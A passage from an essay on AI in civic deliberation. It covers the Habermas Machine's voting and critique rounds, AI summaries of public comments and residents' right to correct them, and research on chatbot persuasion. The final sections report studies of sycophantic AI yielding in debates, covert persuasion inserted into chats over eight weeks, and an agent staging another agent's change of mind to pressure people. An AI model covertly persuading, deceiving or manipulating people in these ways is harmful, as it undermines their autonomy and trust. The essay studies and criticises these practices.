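6. The machine drafts again, this time using the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques. The members rank the new statements and finally choose between the best of them and the earlier winner.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The members never read one another's paragraphs, and they know that an algorithm wrote the group statements.

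Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model from 2022. The one that writes has 70 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. The one that predicts has only 1.4 billion, and it learned from rankings that earlier participants had made. It gives each statement a score *r* for a particular member, chosen so that the probability of her preferring statement X to statement Y is

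e^(*r*X) / (e^(*r*X) + e^(*r*Y)).

If X scores 2 and Y scores 1, for example, the predicted chance that she prefers X is about 73%. The same statement can score high for a cyclist and low for the shop owner, because the score depends on what each person wrote.

In the machine's predecessor, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, combined the scores directly. They used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

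*W* = [ (1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α)),

where *u*ᵢ is member *i*'s predicted agreement and α sets how much inequality matters. When α is 0, *W* is the plain average. As α grows, the least satisfied member counts for more, until at infinity only that member counts, a rule that economists name after Rawls. Suppose one statement would get scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and another would get five 4s. The average favors the first, 5 to 4, and the Rawlsian rule favors the second, 4 to 1. In practice the choice mattered less than one might expect, since Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in how far people agreed with the statements the different rules picked.

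Averaging also has the weakness of treating one person's 6 as equal to another's, which rewards exaggeration. The 2024 machine uses only the order of the scores, so even if the owner writes that a statement would be an outrage, she can do no more than rank it last. Palomo Hernández criticizes the machine's idea of fairness as utilitarian, but he bases this on the 2022 averaging rule, which the later version had dropped. Other researchers have returned to focusing on the least satisfied member. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes algorithms that search for a better statement as they write it, scoring each version by how well it fits the opinion of the member it suits least.

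### Five people and three statements

The Schulze method compares candidates in pairs, and a candidate that beats all the others wins. Suppose the machine has three candidate statements for a group of five people. Statement A would close the street all day, B would close it from eleven to six, and C would leave it open.

| Members | Real ranking | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Two cyclists | A, B, C | A, B, C |
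| Two shopkeepers | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| A father of two | B, A, C | A, B, C |

In the real rankings, the shopkeepers and the father prefer B to A, and the cyclists and the father prefer B to C. B wins both contests 3 to 2, so it should be the group's statement. B would have lost a count of first choices, because only one person ranks it first.

But the father's paragraph was mostly about traffic noise outside his children's bedroom, and the model predicted his ranking as if he strongly supported an all-day closure. With that ranking, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2. The count is correct, but the wrong statement wins because the model swapped two neighboring places in his ranking.

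If the machine shows the group only statement A, the members can't know that B existed, or that B lost because of a vote the father never cast. Only the critique round can reveal the error, when he writes that he would rather let the vans in before eleven. In the actual experiments, the members ranked several winners before writing critiques, which gave them an earlier chance to catch such a mistake. That chance isn't dependable, because the same model, reading the same paragraph, helped pick all of those winners and may have misjudged him each time.

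A lot therefore depends on the predictions. When the researchers removed parts of the machine to see what each contributed, the simulated election mattered most for how strongly people endorsed the statements. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. They suggest letting members see and correct their predicted rankings, and having the system ask a member a question when a prediction is uncertain. For the father, a correction at that point would be better than a critique, because B would still be among the candidates. A larger model would not necessarily predict better. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted people's rankings significantly worse than the small trained model did, though Gemini 1.5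 Pro is now an old model.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose that in a group of nine, four people rank the statements A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method resolves this cycle by comparing chains of victories, where a chain is as strong as the smallest winning vote in it. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5. A's direct victory over B also has a strength of 6, while the chain from B to A through C has a strength of 5. A therefore wins, and the method has in effect overridden C's victory over A, the narrowest of the three results.

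The designers chose this rule largely because it keeps near-copies of a statement from splitting its vote, which is a real danger when one model writes all the candidates. For example, three versions of B that differ by a few words might compete against C in a group where three people want a partial closure and two want none. If each person voted only for a favorite, B's three supporters might split their votes among its versions, and C would win with two. In pairwise contests, each version of B beats C by 3 to 2.

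Even a fair count can only pick out one of the 16 candidate statements, so if none of them mentions parking for disabled drivers, the winning statement won't either. The researchers kept the model from proposing the same statement twice, but they didn't build in anything to make the candidates cover the range of opinion in the group.

The count also gives everyone an equal vote. Spang and Coeckelbergh object to this in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, a letter responding to the 2024 paper. The shop owner could lose her business, while a cyclist might gain a more pleasant ride. But weighting votes by stakes would again reward people for exaggerating, and somebody would have to judge whose stakes were real. Members of a citizens' assembly also have equal votes, but the owner can tell the others what she could lose, and they can consider that when they vote. With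 the machine, they learn about it only if it appears in the draft.

### What the experiments found

The experiments took place in 2023 and involved a total of 5,734 adults from the United Kingdom. Participants answered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatize the National Health Service.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had instructions, practice and the promise of a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for length (the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105). A separate set of 155 raters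 found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The raters saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

A lead of 56 to 44 over amateurs doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. The amateurs may also have done as well at bringing opinions closer together, which matters more. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions converged about as much in rounds where the human's statement won, and they infer that the caucus procedure itself may cause the convergence. The machine's clearest advantage is speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds while the human mediators needed several minutes.

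The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on the minority side of a question from the percentage on the majority side. A group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. Across three sets of groups, with 1,692 people in all, the score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

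For comparison, another 372 people read and rated one another's written opinions but saw no group statements. Their groups became no less divided. Tessler and colleagues present this as evidence that mediation does more than exposure to other people's views, which seems right. But neither these people nor the machine's users could reply to one another. The experiment had no groups that talked for 15 minutes without the machine, so we can't tell from it whether the machine reduces division more than a conversation would.

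Participants reported no change in their view in 60% of rounds and a shift toward the group's opinion in 30%. Yet in two thirds of rounds they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. Some may have changed their minds without noticing. Others may just have preferred the machine's wording, or found in the statement a qualification they would have made themselves with more than five minutes to write.

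The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people recruited by the Sortition Foundation to match the UK population. The assembly met for three weekly one-hour sessions and heard no experts. On five of nine questions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinion on Brexit didn't move. The researchers checked whether slanted drafts had caused the shifts and found no significant link between the lean of a group's statements and the direction in which its members' opinions moved.

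### Members who never meet

Palomo Hernández points out that a member only writes an opinion, ranks some statements, writes a critique and ranks again. She does all this alone, so she never has to defend her position to someone who rejects it. In his view, this rules out deliberation from the outset, and any change of mind comes from a statement that an algorithm predicts people will find acceptable, rather than from an argument with other citizens. Bernard Reber, a philosopher at Sciences Po in Paris, writes in *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse* that systems of this kind resemble "sophisticated surveys more than genuine deliberations".

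In *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Sætra (2024) imagines people in separate pods making policy by talking only to the machine. He thinks they would lose the friction that makes up much of deliberation's value, because an opponent's anger can show others which of her values is at stake. He also notes that the 2024 study didn't measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another. If they didn't, the machine might have produced wording they could agree on without resolving the underlying conflict.

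In 2026, Tessler and colleagues conceded much of this. They agree that caucus mediation largely lacks what helps people build trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that a proposal may fail if the people who have to carry it out don't trust one another. They argue in favor of caucus mediation that people who write privately feel less pressure to say what is socially acceptable. A member might admit to the machine that she dislikes the market because of the crowd it attracts, which she would never say at a table of eight. In surveys after the experiments, participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwelcome pressure to adopt a view. Tessler and colleagues also ask critics to consider the people an assembly leaves out, since software could in principle collect everyone's opinion.

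That last argument is weaker than it looks. If thousands of residents each type a paragraph and never hear from one another, the town has included them in collecting opinions, but they haven't deliberated with anybody. The argument about candor is better, but it supports a private stage before people meet, and organizers who use the technology can still hold that meeting.

AI mediators can also work while people talk. Hale and Gratch had 164 people play an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund, and each side had left the other a bad review. A mediator could step in after any message. AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than untrained human mediators did, and they suggested more trade-offs, such as a refund in exchange for removing a review. There was only marginal evidence that they also led to better deals for the two sides. The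 buyer was always a language model, so the study can't show whether two people would have come to trust each other. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three people talked directly about how to divide money among charities. They felt about equally heard with an AI facilitator (4.4 on average) and without one (4.5). An organizer can therefore use an AI mediator without adopting the isolation in the Habermas Machine's protocol.

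### Agreement as the goal

An impartial mediator favors neither the shopkeepers nor the cyclists, but it does favor agreement. The designers of the Habermas Machine trained it to produce statements that people would endorse, and they named it after a philosopher who, according to them, expected rational people to agree when they deliberate under ideal conditions.

Palomo Hernández thinks they misread Habermas, who asks speakers to be oriented toward agreement, meaning that each tries to convince the others rather than simply impose a position. He doesn't require them to reach agreement, and in a 2022 article he called consensus "unattainable". According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the scholar Volpe similarly argues that a system built to maximize consensus may work against people's freedom to reach their own conclusions through discussion. Palomo Hernández adds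 that a session with the machine can't end with people discovering that two positions are irreconcilable, because that would mean the machine had failed.

The designers, Tessler and colleagues, reply in the 2026 paper that "common ground" is looser than consensus. They define it as whatever people accept for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A group statement could record that members agree on protecting ambulance access and disagree about mornings, which would give the assembly a useful agenda for its next meeting. People might also endorse a statement that isn't quite what they wanted because they think the process was fair.

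This answers the charge that the machine can only report unity, but it doesn't remove the bias toward agreement. The machine still selects the statement it predicts people will like, and they may like an honest account of a bitter split less than a vague sentence about balancing everyone's needs. Tessler and colleagues worry that larger groups would get short, bland statements. Rankings also show only which of the available statements each member likes best, so five people who dislike all four statements will still produce a winner. Participants in the experiments also rated separately how strongly they endorsed each statement. A town could use those ratings to reject a winner that too few members support, much as assemblies do with recommendations. A session could then end without agreement and not be considered a failure.

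A mediator is sometimes most helpful when it suggests something new. The LessWrong explainer describes a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement proposed that the government encourage turnout by means other than fines. None of the participants had raised this idea. It may have helped, since four of the five ended up opposed to fines. But nobody in the group could be asked to defend it, whereas members of a citizens' assembly could question whoever made such a proposal about what it would cost.

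Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine treats its final statement as settling the matter, when democratic decisions should stay open to challenge. The designers say they intend its output as a proposal for people to criticize, change or reject. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) go further in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, warning against ever using such statements as binding decisions. They think the statements can help a public understand itself, find unexpected agreement and see possible directions. The software can't settle this dispute, because it depends on what the council does with the statement.

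### Preferences fixed at the start

According to Palomo Hernández, the machine also takes preferences as given and only works out which text best satisfies them. Revel and Pénigaud make the related observation that the machine infers most of the preferences it counts instead of asking people for them.

The critics have a point about each simulated election, even though people's positions did move in the experiments. The election relies on the members' views from a few minutes earlier, before they knew anything about the others' concerns. Suppose the shop owner would gladly accept a partial closure once she learned that a neighbor can't sleep because of the noise. The model predicts her vote from a paragraph she wrote before she knew about him, so it may discard the statement that would have won her over.

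The later steps partly correct this. By the time she ranks the real statements and writes her critique, she has read a draft that may mention the neighbor, and she can take that into account. So the machine takes preferences as given within each simulated election, but not over the whole session. She still learns only what the draft includes about the others, and she sees their reasons only in its wording.

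All of this assumes she writes honestly. She might claim to want the street open all day in order to pull the compromise toward eleven o'clock. Counting rankings reduces what she can gain this way but doesn't eliminate it, and Tessler and colleagues expect that people who use the machine repeatedly could learn to manipulate it. In a face-to-face discussion, a neighbor who knows her might point out that she told him something different last week.

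### What a critique can change

In the three main sets of groups, members preferred the statement revised after the critique round to the earlier winner 64 to 68% of the time. That might have been only because they had put in more work by then. To check, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, one that was given the critiques and one that wasn't. The groups ranked the statements from the first version higher, so the content of the critiques did make a difference.

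The researchers also estimated how much weight the machine gave to majority and minority opinions. They used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and placed each opinion and statement on a line from "no" to "yes". If the majority's average position is at 0 and the minority's at 1, a statement at 0.5 gives the two camps equal weight. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements matched that share, at 0.29. After the critiques, it rose to 0.36.

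The second figure is about what one would hope for from a mediator that is ready to revise, because the people whom the first draft served worst had the most to object to. A strict proportionalist could still call it unfair to the majority. The method is rough, since a text's place on the line matches its author's stated position only moderately well (a correlation of 0.64). The extra weight didn't stop people from drifting toward the majority. Over the course of deliberation, the majority camp grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority camp in 20 to 26%.

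The machine's statements also depend on what each member writes at the start. In the 2022 study, Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out when they generated a statement, and those members were more likely to dissent from it. A member whose paragraph the machine misreads may be in much the same position as one whose paragraph it never received.

A critique can also have very little effect. In the session on compulsory voting, the revised statements differed from the earlier winner only in minor details, and one participant still disagreed with the others at the end. Someone in that position gets no explanation of why her objection failed. A candidate statement may have included it and lost in the count, or no candidate may have included it, and she can't find out which. A human chair who left her point out would at least have to answer when she asked. Organizers could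 fill some of this gap by attaching a short note to each critique explaining what changed in response or, if nothing did, which statement beat the one she wanted.

Larger groups would make this harder. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. A resident's critique could easily correct her own table's statement, but to affect the final one, her objection to a single sentence would have to remain after two more rounds of combining statements that were already compromises. *Habermolt* reuses the machine's design but has AI delegates write in place of the residents, so a critique may not come from the person it concerns.

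The critique round therefore provides a limited form of openness to persuasion. A member who objects can change the text, and the evidence suggests that members of a minority often do. But the draft can change without the objection persuading the machine or any other member.

Mutual justification is mostly missing. The shop owner can write "no vans, no deal" and affect the next draft as much as if she had explained her deliveries, because the system uses information about what she will accept, not whether her reasons are good. If the others come to accept vans until eleven, the draft may have persuaded them, or it may have looked like the best bargain available. This is the difference Habermas drew between an agreement and a contract. The machine provides the equal vote that is part of equal standing, but it doesn't require the owner and the others to answer each other.

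## AI summarizers and the right to correct them

Like a mediator, an AI that summarizes the 1,400 comments about the shopping street for the council takes no side, so it doesn't have to be open to persuasion about the closure. Residents care whether they can recognize their own reasons in the summary, and whether somebody will correct it if they can't.

### Faithful, proportionate and contestable

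A summary is faithful if it adds nothing that people didn't say and keeps the reasons they gave. It is proportionate if a reader gets roughly the right idea of how common each view is. It is contestable if the people it describes can see how it represents what they said, object, and get errors fixed before anyone acts on it.

Suppose the council reads that about half of residents oppose the closure, "including eleven from one housing block". This is accurate, but it leaves out the reason for the objection, which was a worry about ambulances. The council could respond to that worry by planning another route for them, but it can do little about an objection with no reason attached. A different summary might give ambulances and deliveries a paragraph each, with no numbers. It would keep both reasons but leave councillors thinking they were equally common. A summary with neither fault would still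 not be contestable if residents first saw it after the council had voted.

Researchers often use a narrower definition of faithfulness. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) counts a summary as faithful if the source supports every claim in it, and separately scores coverage, the share of the source's main arguments that the summary includes. The summary that omits the ambulances would pass that faithfulness test. It might also score well on coverage, because somebody has to decide which arguments are "main" and an objection from eleven people may not qualify.

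A summary of 1,400 people's views can include a full sentence about ambulances and still be proportionate if it gives the number of people who raised the issue, which was eleven. Proportionality can't mean dividing the space by headcount, because those eleven people are 0.8% of the group and would get only four words in a 500-word summary.

### How models summarize many opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 models summarize them in batches of 10 to 300. There were too many pairs of summaries and opinions for people to read, so a small model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary captured each opinion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summarizers averaged between 0.55 and 0.62 across four qualities, including neutrality and usefulness for policy. Scores improved until a batch held about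 100 opinions and then leveled off.

The researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model was worse at representing those who said yes than those who didn't. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on how AI changes life.

Another of their comparisons is closer to the ambulance case. On tariffs, they used software to find people whose comments were unlike those of others with the same position, such as someone who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race. Most models represented these people less well too, by about 0.03 on average. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. Most of the people with unusual comments didn't feel they were in a minority, so a town couldn't find residents with unusual reasons by asking who felt outnumbered.

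The gaps are consistent but small and aren't necessarily unfair, because a proportionate summary should say less about a rare view than about a common one. Many people who felt outnumbered also wrote hesitant answers, which are hard for any summary to capture. The scoring model's scores matched human ratings only moderately (a correlation of about 0.48), though general-purpose language models did much worse at the same job.

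AI models seem to have more trouble identifying a commenter's reasons than their position. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods stores must stock to accept food benefits. The models had to decide whether each comment supported the rule and name its main argument in a word or two. On 150 comments that the researchers had labeled themselves, the models got the position right 93 to 96% of the time. But all four agreed on the main argument in only 1.4% of comments, and in 78% they gave three or four different answers.

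In one comment, a convenience store worker wrote that fixed display quantities would make fresh food spoil. One model labeled the comment "inventory waste", another "small store burden", and two "small business impact". An official who reads "inventory waste" might lower the required quantities, while one who reads "small business impact" might exempt small stores.

Some of this disagreement is only about wording, and labels of one or two words probably exaggerate it. When the researchers supplied a list of 17 categories based on experts' earlier analysis, full agreement rose to 29.9%. But the models still matched the human labels for the argument only 41 to 70% of the time, and a fixed list has no category for an unexpected argument. The human labels weren't a stable standard either, since the reader changed 21 of them in a sample of 40 comments after seeing what the models had written.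 A comment may often have no single correct main argument, which is a good reason to ask the person who wrote it.

### Counting before writing

One way to stop a language model from smoothing over disagreement is to combine the opinions before the model writes the summary. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tried this on film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. Their system records each critic's verdict on a fixed list of aspects, such as plot and pacing, then calculates the overall set of verdicts that departs least from the individual ones. A language model writes the text only after that. Some strong models, including GPT-5, handled disagreement reasonably well without these steps, but others did not. With the steps, weaker models did about as well as stronger ones.

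The method would help less with the street, because it would preserve the worry about ambulances only if somebody had put emergency access on the list. Even then, it would record a verdict without the story behind it.

Other methods check the proportions afterwards. In *REFER* (2025), one AI agent counts how often each opinion occurs, another compares the draft summary with the counts, and a third revises it. Aghaebe and colleagues note that including these counts in the prompt works less consistently with smaller models. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) treats the statements in a summary as an elected committee and counts each comment as a vote for the statements closest to it in meaning. In a trial with 75 comments about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, this check showed that a ten-statement summary under-represented people who wanted better traffic flow.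 The trial supports the check, but it doesn't show that language models make the same error, because an older program had picked the ten statements.

### Links back to the speaker

A summary is easier to check when each claim links to its source. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) describe VoicesView, a tool they built that retrieves ten public comments on a topic from recorded council meetings and summarizes them. Every claim links to the moment in the video when someone made the point.

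The researchers surveyed 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle before and after they used the tool. The share who correctly answered a question about how council meetings work rose from 53% to 74%, and the share who agreed that their voice is heard in local government rose from 28% to 46%. The second increase is a little worrying because using the tool had not made either council listen to anyone. People can evidently feel more heard after reading what their neighbors said, so a council shouldn't treat that feeling as proof that it has listened.

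Links protect against invented claims but don't show what a summary leaves out. In Seattle, the tool searched 1,292 comments, and a summary of ten could represent those ten accurately while giving a poor idea of the rest.

### Checking in the room

Participants can also check a summary while they still remember the conversation. The Dutch company Dembrane makes software for this, and a 40-member citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, used it in 2026. *Deliberation in Europe's Most Multilingual Country* (MacDonald-Nelson and Terry, 2026) reports that a phone in the middle of each table transcribed the discussion without identifying the speakers, and that members could pause it to speak off the record. Afterwards, members and facilitators reviewed the software's analysis together and corrected any errors. They then used the analysis, translated where necessary, to report to the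 whole assembly.

If the software had summarized a discussion of the shopping street as "members worried about access," the woman with the bad hip could say she had meant access to the pharmacy, and her neighbor could say he had meant access for ambulances. They could then fix the line in a minute.

The facilitators in Esch also gave members later chances to catch mistakes. In *Recommendations & final report*, Anton and Thielen (2026) write that the team merged similar ideas from different languages while trying to preserve what people had meant, and brought each session's results back to later sessions. In the final vote, members could register agreement, a minor concern or a serious objection.

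MacDonald-Nelson and Terry report that the software took pressure off the facilitators and helped members see their contributions reflected in their own words. But both work for DemocracyNext, which helped design the assembly, and a co-founder of Dembrane was there throughout to make sure the software worked. They don't report how many errors members found or missed. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) gives Dembrane's own figures of almost 3,000 projects and about 20,000 conversations, which measure how much people use the tool, not how accurate it is. The post also points out that better analysis can't make an unrepresentative group representative.

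Some facilitators dislike the whole approach. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) quotes one who calls sorting ideas into themes "the heart of the process", and another practitioner who warns of a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and what they produced. The paper, co-written by Dembrane's chief executive, advises against handing a group a finished summary as "what you said" and recommends a rough draft that members take apart and revise. Participants in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) were similarly happy for AI to tag, group and flag comments but wanted people to make the final decisions about analysis and wording.

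This criticism is mostly about people losing practice at deliberation, but it also gives a reason to doubt how much a correction round can achieve. People may accept a tidy version of their views because it sounds better than what they said, as some participants in the Habermas Machine experiments may have done. So members who approve a summary may be adopting its categories rather than confirming that it is faithful. As a precaution, they could write down their main reason before they see the draft.

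### Recorded voices

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, relied less on paraphrase and let people hear one another. They studied losers' consent, which is when people who don't get their way still accept the decision as fair. They divided 181 people in the United States into four groups. Two groups took a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and their views on three workplace policies, such as a $30 minimum wage. One of these groups, and one that had not been interviewed, then explored a display of the interviewees, arranged by how much each seemed to support the policy. Clicking on a person showed their background, excerpts from their interview and recordings of their voice. On average, people opened four profiles and listened for six minutes. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

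Among people who hadn't taken the interview, those who saw the display trusted the outcome more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood the decision better (by 0.77). The display also made people see others as more rational and more worthy of respect. It didn't measurably change their support for the policies or make them noticeably more willing to talk to the others.

Trust rose by only about 0.18 among people who had taken the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If so, the design works least well for the people whose views it represents.

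The researchers also made the display deliberately unrepresentative. To make everyone lose, they selected profiles whose average support matched the decision they were about to announce. Trust rose anyway, so participants' trust is poor evidence that a summary is proportionate. The experiment cannot separate the effect of hearing voices from that of reading people's backgrounds or seeing the spread of opinion.

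Recordings preserve a speaker's wording, which would reassure the participant who feared that AI might "change my words". But a language model still chose the excerpts. If it chose the resident's joke about the mayor and left out her nineteen-minute wait for an ambulance, the result would be unfaithful even though every word was hers. The model also estimated each person's support from the interview and was right 82% of the time on average. People could correct its estimate through a control labeled "Disagree with prediction?".

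### Too many comments to read

At 100 words each, 1,400 comments would take nearly ten hours to read. Tessler and colleagues observe that with 1,000 opinions it is already hard to tell whether the model based a text on opinions it made up. A spot check wouldn't reliably catch omissions, because a random sample of 100 comments has about a 44% chance of including none of the eleven about ambulances.

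Each resident, however, only has to check her own comment. If the organizers show her where it ended up in the summary, she can spot in a minute a mistake that an auditor might never find. Her own comment can't tell her whether the summary reflects how many people held each view, so the organizers still need someone to check the counts.

Both jobs get easier if the town summarizes table by table, as Tessler and colleagues propose for the Habermas Machine's group statements. They borrowed the idea from AI safety research on how people can supervise work too large to judge as a whole. In one earlier project, a model summarized a book in pieces and then combined the summaries. If 140 tables of ten were grouped into 14 clusters, nobody checking a step would have to read more than 14 short texts, and if the ambulances were left out, residents could find the step where that happened. Tessler and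 colleagues also cite an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when a model helped them.

But each extra round of summarizing is another chance to lose a concern. Suppose the eleven residents are at eleven different tables, and each summary has an even chance of leaving out a concern that only one of its sources mentions. Five or six table summaries would mention ambulances, and perhaps three cluster summaries would. Someone reading those three couldn't tell whether three people or three hundred were worried. Attaching a running count to each concern would help readers judge how many people shared it, but it wouldn't restore a concern that a table's summary had dropped. Putting the eleven at one or two tables would help their concern survive the first summaries, but their neighbors at other tables wouldn't hear it until later. Tessler and colleagues have not yet tested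 the scheme.

### Accuracy or reciprocity

Weinberg comes close to proposing a right of correction. He wants organizers to show participants how the software categorized and weighted their contributions, to return summaries to them before decision-makers see the text, and to offer redress to anyone the software misrepresented.

The right to correct an AI summary needs limits. If forty shopkeepers ask for more about deliveries and nobody from the housing block replies, the shopkeepers' corrections could make the summary less proportionate. A resident should be able to insist that the summary accurately state her view and her reasons, but not that it make her view look more common.

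Correcting an AI summary can seem to be only a matter of accuracy. When a bank corrects a misspelled name, it isn't exchanging reasons with its customer. Likewise, a summarizer changes a line because the resident knows best what she meant, whether or not her reason is good.

Residents would need the right to correct summaries even if the summarizer never made a mistake. A woman who typed "access will be terrible" might read a perfect summary of her comment and realize that she hadn't mentioned ambulances. Letting her add them treats her as someone who is still taking part, not just as the source of a comment. This is part of equal standing, and the organizers owe it to her because software can't have obligations. One of them has to read her request and either change the summary or tell her why not.

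A corrected summary only gets her reason to the council. Mutual justification also requires the council to answer it, and governments often don't. According to *Lost in Translation* (2025), Colombia's government said that citizens' comments had improved its plan for AI. The final version, published six days after the consultation closed, kept the draft's structure and content and didn't indicate what the comments had changed. In Esch, city staff commented on the draft recommendations while the assembly was still meeting, and members read the comments and revised their text before voting.

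## AI in the discussion and its effects on citizens

An AI participant affects the residents themselves because it talks to them while they are making up their minds, whereas a summarizer affects what the council reads after they have finished speaking. The AI participant may change what residents think about the street and how they treat one another. Researchers have found that either effect can occur without the other.

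### Who moves, and for how long

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot changed its position more than the people it debated. Participants debated topics such as GPS trackers for children with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take the opposite side. On a five-point scale, participants' positions moved by about 0.9 points, hardly more than the 0.75 among people who only read an opposing statement. The model's position moved by 1.2 points, or 1.5 when it had personal information about its opponent. The two sides ended closer together in 133 of 166 conversations, and in 89 of those the model had done most of the moving. Personal stories were the messages most likely to precede a change on either side.

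Some of this was probably sycophancy, or a failure to keep to an assigned role. Whatever the cause, the model's new position normally ends with the conversation, while people keep at least part of the change in their views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had some people discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favorably and others with one that gave a balanced view. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

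So the persuasion is one-way mainly after the conversation ends. The cyclist takes his new view to the assembly and votes on it, while the chatbot starts the next conversation from its old position. If the same system is used at all five of the assembly's tables, an engineer who refutes it at one table doesn't change what it says at the other four. A persuasive resident reaches only her own table, and if somebody refutes her, she will probably drop or soften the argument by the next weekend.

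A briefing booklet can also change people's views without being open to persuasion itself. People accept this because both camps can check the booklet before it is printed and every member gets the same one. A chatbot writes something different for each person, so nobody can approve its words in advance. How much this matters depends on how persuasive the chatbot is.

### How persuasive AI is

AI is very persuasive in direct contests with humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared it with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters. Among participants who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various kinds of human persuader. Coaching the debaters didn't close the gap, but limiting the AI to a human's output did, which suggests that organizers could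 remove much of its advantage with a word limit.

A chatbot's persuasive effect in everyday use can be tiny. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for general use. For eight weeks, one group's version inserted arguments against the user's view of universal basic income when the conversation allowed. Opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have shifted support by about 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of inserted arguments would have shifted it by about 1 point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

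Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since chatbots can't force people into political arguments. But the larger figure is the relevant one for a citizens' assembly, because its members came to discuss the street, which is the only item on the agenda. Seeing what the system was doing would not be enough to protect them. People rated the open conversation as much more of an attempt to persuade them than a neutral chat, but it still changed their views.

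Telling a system not to take sides may not stop it from influencing opinion. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. Two versions of the model argued for opposite positions, and a third was non-directive. Opinion shifted in the assigned direction with the first two and toward feminism with the third. The paper distinguishes influence through argument from influence through sycophantic accommodation, so a system can apparently change people's opinions just by going along with them.

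Designers can make an AI appear open-minded in order to persuade people. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI agent tries to persuade a person. In some conditions, it also tries to persuade a second agent that plays another listener. The idea is that people will conform when they see the second agent change its mind. Habermas would call this strategic action. At an assembly it would be a fraud, because members would take the staged change of mind as evidence that the argument was good.

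### The Deliberative Poll as a benchmark

A chatbot's influence on opinion can be good or bad. If a chatbot tells a resident about an alternative ambulance route and she drops her objection, it has probably helped her. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the Deliberative Poll as a standard for telling good influence from bad without first having to agree on what people should believe. If chatbots shift opinion in the same directions as a poll did, the paper treats that as initial evidence that the influence is desirable.

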